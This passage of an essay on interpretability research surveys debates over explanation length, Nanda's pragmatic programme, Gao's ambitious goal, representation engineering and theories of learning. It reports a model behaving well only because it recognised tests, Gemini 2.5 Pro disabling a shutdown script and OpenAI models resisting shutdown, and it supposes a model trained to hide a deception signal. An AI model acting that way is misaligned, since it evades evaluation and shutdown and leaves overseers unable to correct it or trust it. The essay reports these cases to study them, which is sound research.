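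This is some of the best evidence for the compression argument, because it measures how much a shorter account loses. But it depends on requiring a guarantee. An explanation that assumes the errors are random could be short and nearly always right. The researchers suggest relaxing the standard in this way, and ARC takes a similar approach in trying to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights. Gross and colleagues' models also had only one layer, with no ordinary neurons, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs.

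### Repetition, looking things up and AI readers

One optimistic reply to the problem of length is that structure repeats. InceptionV1 has many curve detectors, but one description covers them all except for the angle each one detects. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao expects that as researchers understand small models better, they will find recurring motifs and use them to study larger ones. If so, the length of an explanation would depend on the number of motifs instead of the number of neurons. Nobody has shown how many motifs a large language model contains, and a list of motifs would still leave out individual facts and exceptions.

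People also don't need to hold a whole explanation in their heads. Programmers don't remember every line of a large program, but they can look up the part that matters for a given fault. One commenter on Gao's essay thought this approach would still not give full understanding, because being certain of an answer requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the network makes it wrong, and a person would have to understand the whole network to know that.

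In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, for example, other pieces of the weights could overrule the six that predicted "her" after "The princess lost". The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. Programmers face a milder version of this problem, since a fault can come from a part of the program they didn't inspect. They reduce it by limiting which parts can affect each other, but training doesn't create such limits unless researchers add an incentive for them.

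AI systems could also do the reading. A million copies working at human speed would read two terabytes in about 22 hours, and automated methods already write descriptions of neurons and features. Even Lillicrap and Kording accept that future AI systems may understand networks that people never can. But then the AI systems would understand the network, not people, who would have to decide whether to trust the systems' reports.

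Proofs could help here, because a person can accept a proof from an untrusted AI system without knowing how the system found it, as long as simple software has checked every step. This works only if someone can state precisely what the proof should establish, which is easy for "gives the largest of four numbers" but hard for "never deceives its users".

### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete understanding and proposed that researchers instead start with a problem that matters for safety, pick a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first. If reading a model's written reasoning solves the problem, they shouldn't spend months looking for circuits.

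The team's main example is a problem Anthropic had when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing tests, but this was misleading because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations related to being tested and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers had partly fixed the test without knowing how most of the model works.

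They couldn't be sure that the direction represented only the recognition of tests. If it also represented something about bad behaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check.

Nanda's team explained another case without examining the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the instructions stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer instructions, so the same explanation may not cover every model.

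Nanda's team suspects that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Lillicrap and Kording say something similar about Go, but Nanda's team thinks the readable part is useful enough to justify the work, even though researchers have made little progress on the rest.

The programme has therefore produced useful tools and answers to specific questions, but no assurance about behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Some critics also worry that the programme will discourage discoveries, because Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, and still considers full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for part of the field.

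### The case for full understanding

Gao thinks pragmatic methods are too fragile to rely on. He compares them to fixing a program by changing settings until it works, which leaves the programmer not knowing why it works or when it will stop working. A programmer who uses a debugger, a tool that shows what the program does at each step, may quickly discover several mistaken assumptions. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and thinks knowing why a safety method works is the best guide to whether it will work on them.

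The commenter who doubted that people could look up the details objected to the goal of full understanding because the world is very detailed, AI models pick up much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. If "full understanding" only means having more reliable answers than other methods provide, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to new kinds of AI.

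Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that partial methods may stop working if people rely on them. Suppose developers find a signal of deception and train a model until the signal disappears. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive without producing the signal. Someone who understood the cause of the deception could try to correct it directly. The commenter thought this might take ten years of work and a lot of help from AI systems.

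A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether there could be a good explanation for every small region of the possible inputs but no good explanation for all the inputs together. Something like this already happens in ARC's smallest networks, which follow a different formula in each region. Researchers could still explain a single answer, but a general guarantee would require checking every region, which is practical only for very small networks.

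By late 2026, the ambitious programme had produced very readable circuits in small models trained to be sparse, and a decomposition of an entire small language model. Gao next hopes for a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He admits that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

### Working from the top down

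Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which starts from a concept that people care about, such as honesty, and looks for a matching pattern over many neurons. In a simple version, researchers record a layer's activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average for honest answers) − (average for dishonest answers)

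Researchers can then measure how far new activations point along v, or add some of v to the activations and see whether the model becomes more honest. They don't need to know which neurons produce the pattern or what the rest of the network does, so the size of the model matters much less.

According to the essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and colleagues have used the approach to make models more honest and harder to attack, to remove dangerous knowledge and to change a model's values. The essay gives no figures for these results. Work cited by both sceptics and optimists independently supports the approach. The adjustment to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a single direction, and the linear probe that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests is also a single direction. So in practice the top-down and pragmatic programmes use many of the same tools.

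Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the poor record of older methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most for a network's answer. For one such method, the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. This is a good reason to distrust that method, but we can infer little from it about circuits, because a saliency map describes the input, not the network's internal parts.

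Researchers who work from the top down find only the concepts they look for. The direction they find for honesty may also include something that happens to occur with it in the examples, such as a formal tone. Steering with the direction can show that it affects behaviour, but not how the network arrives at an honest answer or why it might give a dishonest one later.

### Explaining the training instead

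Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining how a network learns instead of what it has learned. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students can understand every line. The rule for changing the weights fits on one:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is how the loss would change with each weight, and η is the step size. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should likewise concentrate on how brains develop and learn, since a person's DNA holds at most about six billion bits of information, much of it redundant.

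In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is beginning to appear. They call it learning mechanics and compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would predict overall quantities, such as how the loss falls during training, rather than describe everything a network contains. They note that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

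Among their evidence are simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly. A very small example multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and has to learn to multiply by a target number s. If both weights start equal and small, and the steps are tiny, the product u = ab changes at the rate:

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Progress is slow at first because u is close to zero. It then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. If u starts at 0.001, it reaches half its target after about 1.9 units of time when s is 2, and after about 3.5 when s is 1. So a network that learns both relationships through separate pairs of weights will learn the stronger one first, and each will seem to appear rather suddenly. This explains the order and timing of learning without describing any finished network. But real networks are much more complicated because they contain nonlinear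 steps such as ReLU.

Theories of learning already have some practical use. Simon and colleagues mention laws that help developers decide how to divide computing power between larger models and more data, and methods for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. They concede that understanding of deep learning remains primitive and that theory still plays little part in everyday work.

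The short part of the explanation leaves out the data, which is its main drawback for someone who wants to know what a particular model will do. The code, the training data and the random starting values together determine the weights almost exactly, but the data may be far too large to read, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could meaningfully understand all of it. Networks with similar training can also develop different mechanisms, such as the Clock and Pizza algorithms. A theory of learning might one day predict which mechanism will develop, and Simon and colleagues hope that such a theory will support interpretability research. Until then, someone who suspects that a model has learned a dangerous exception has to look for it in the trained network or test the model's behaviour.
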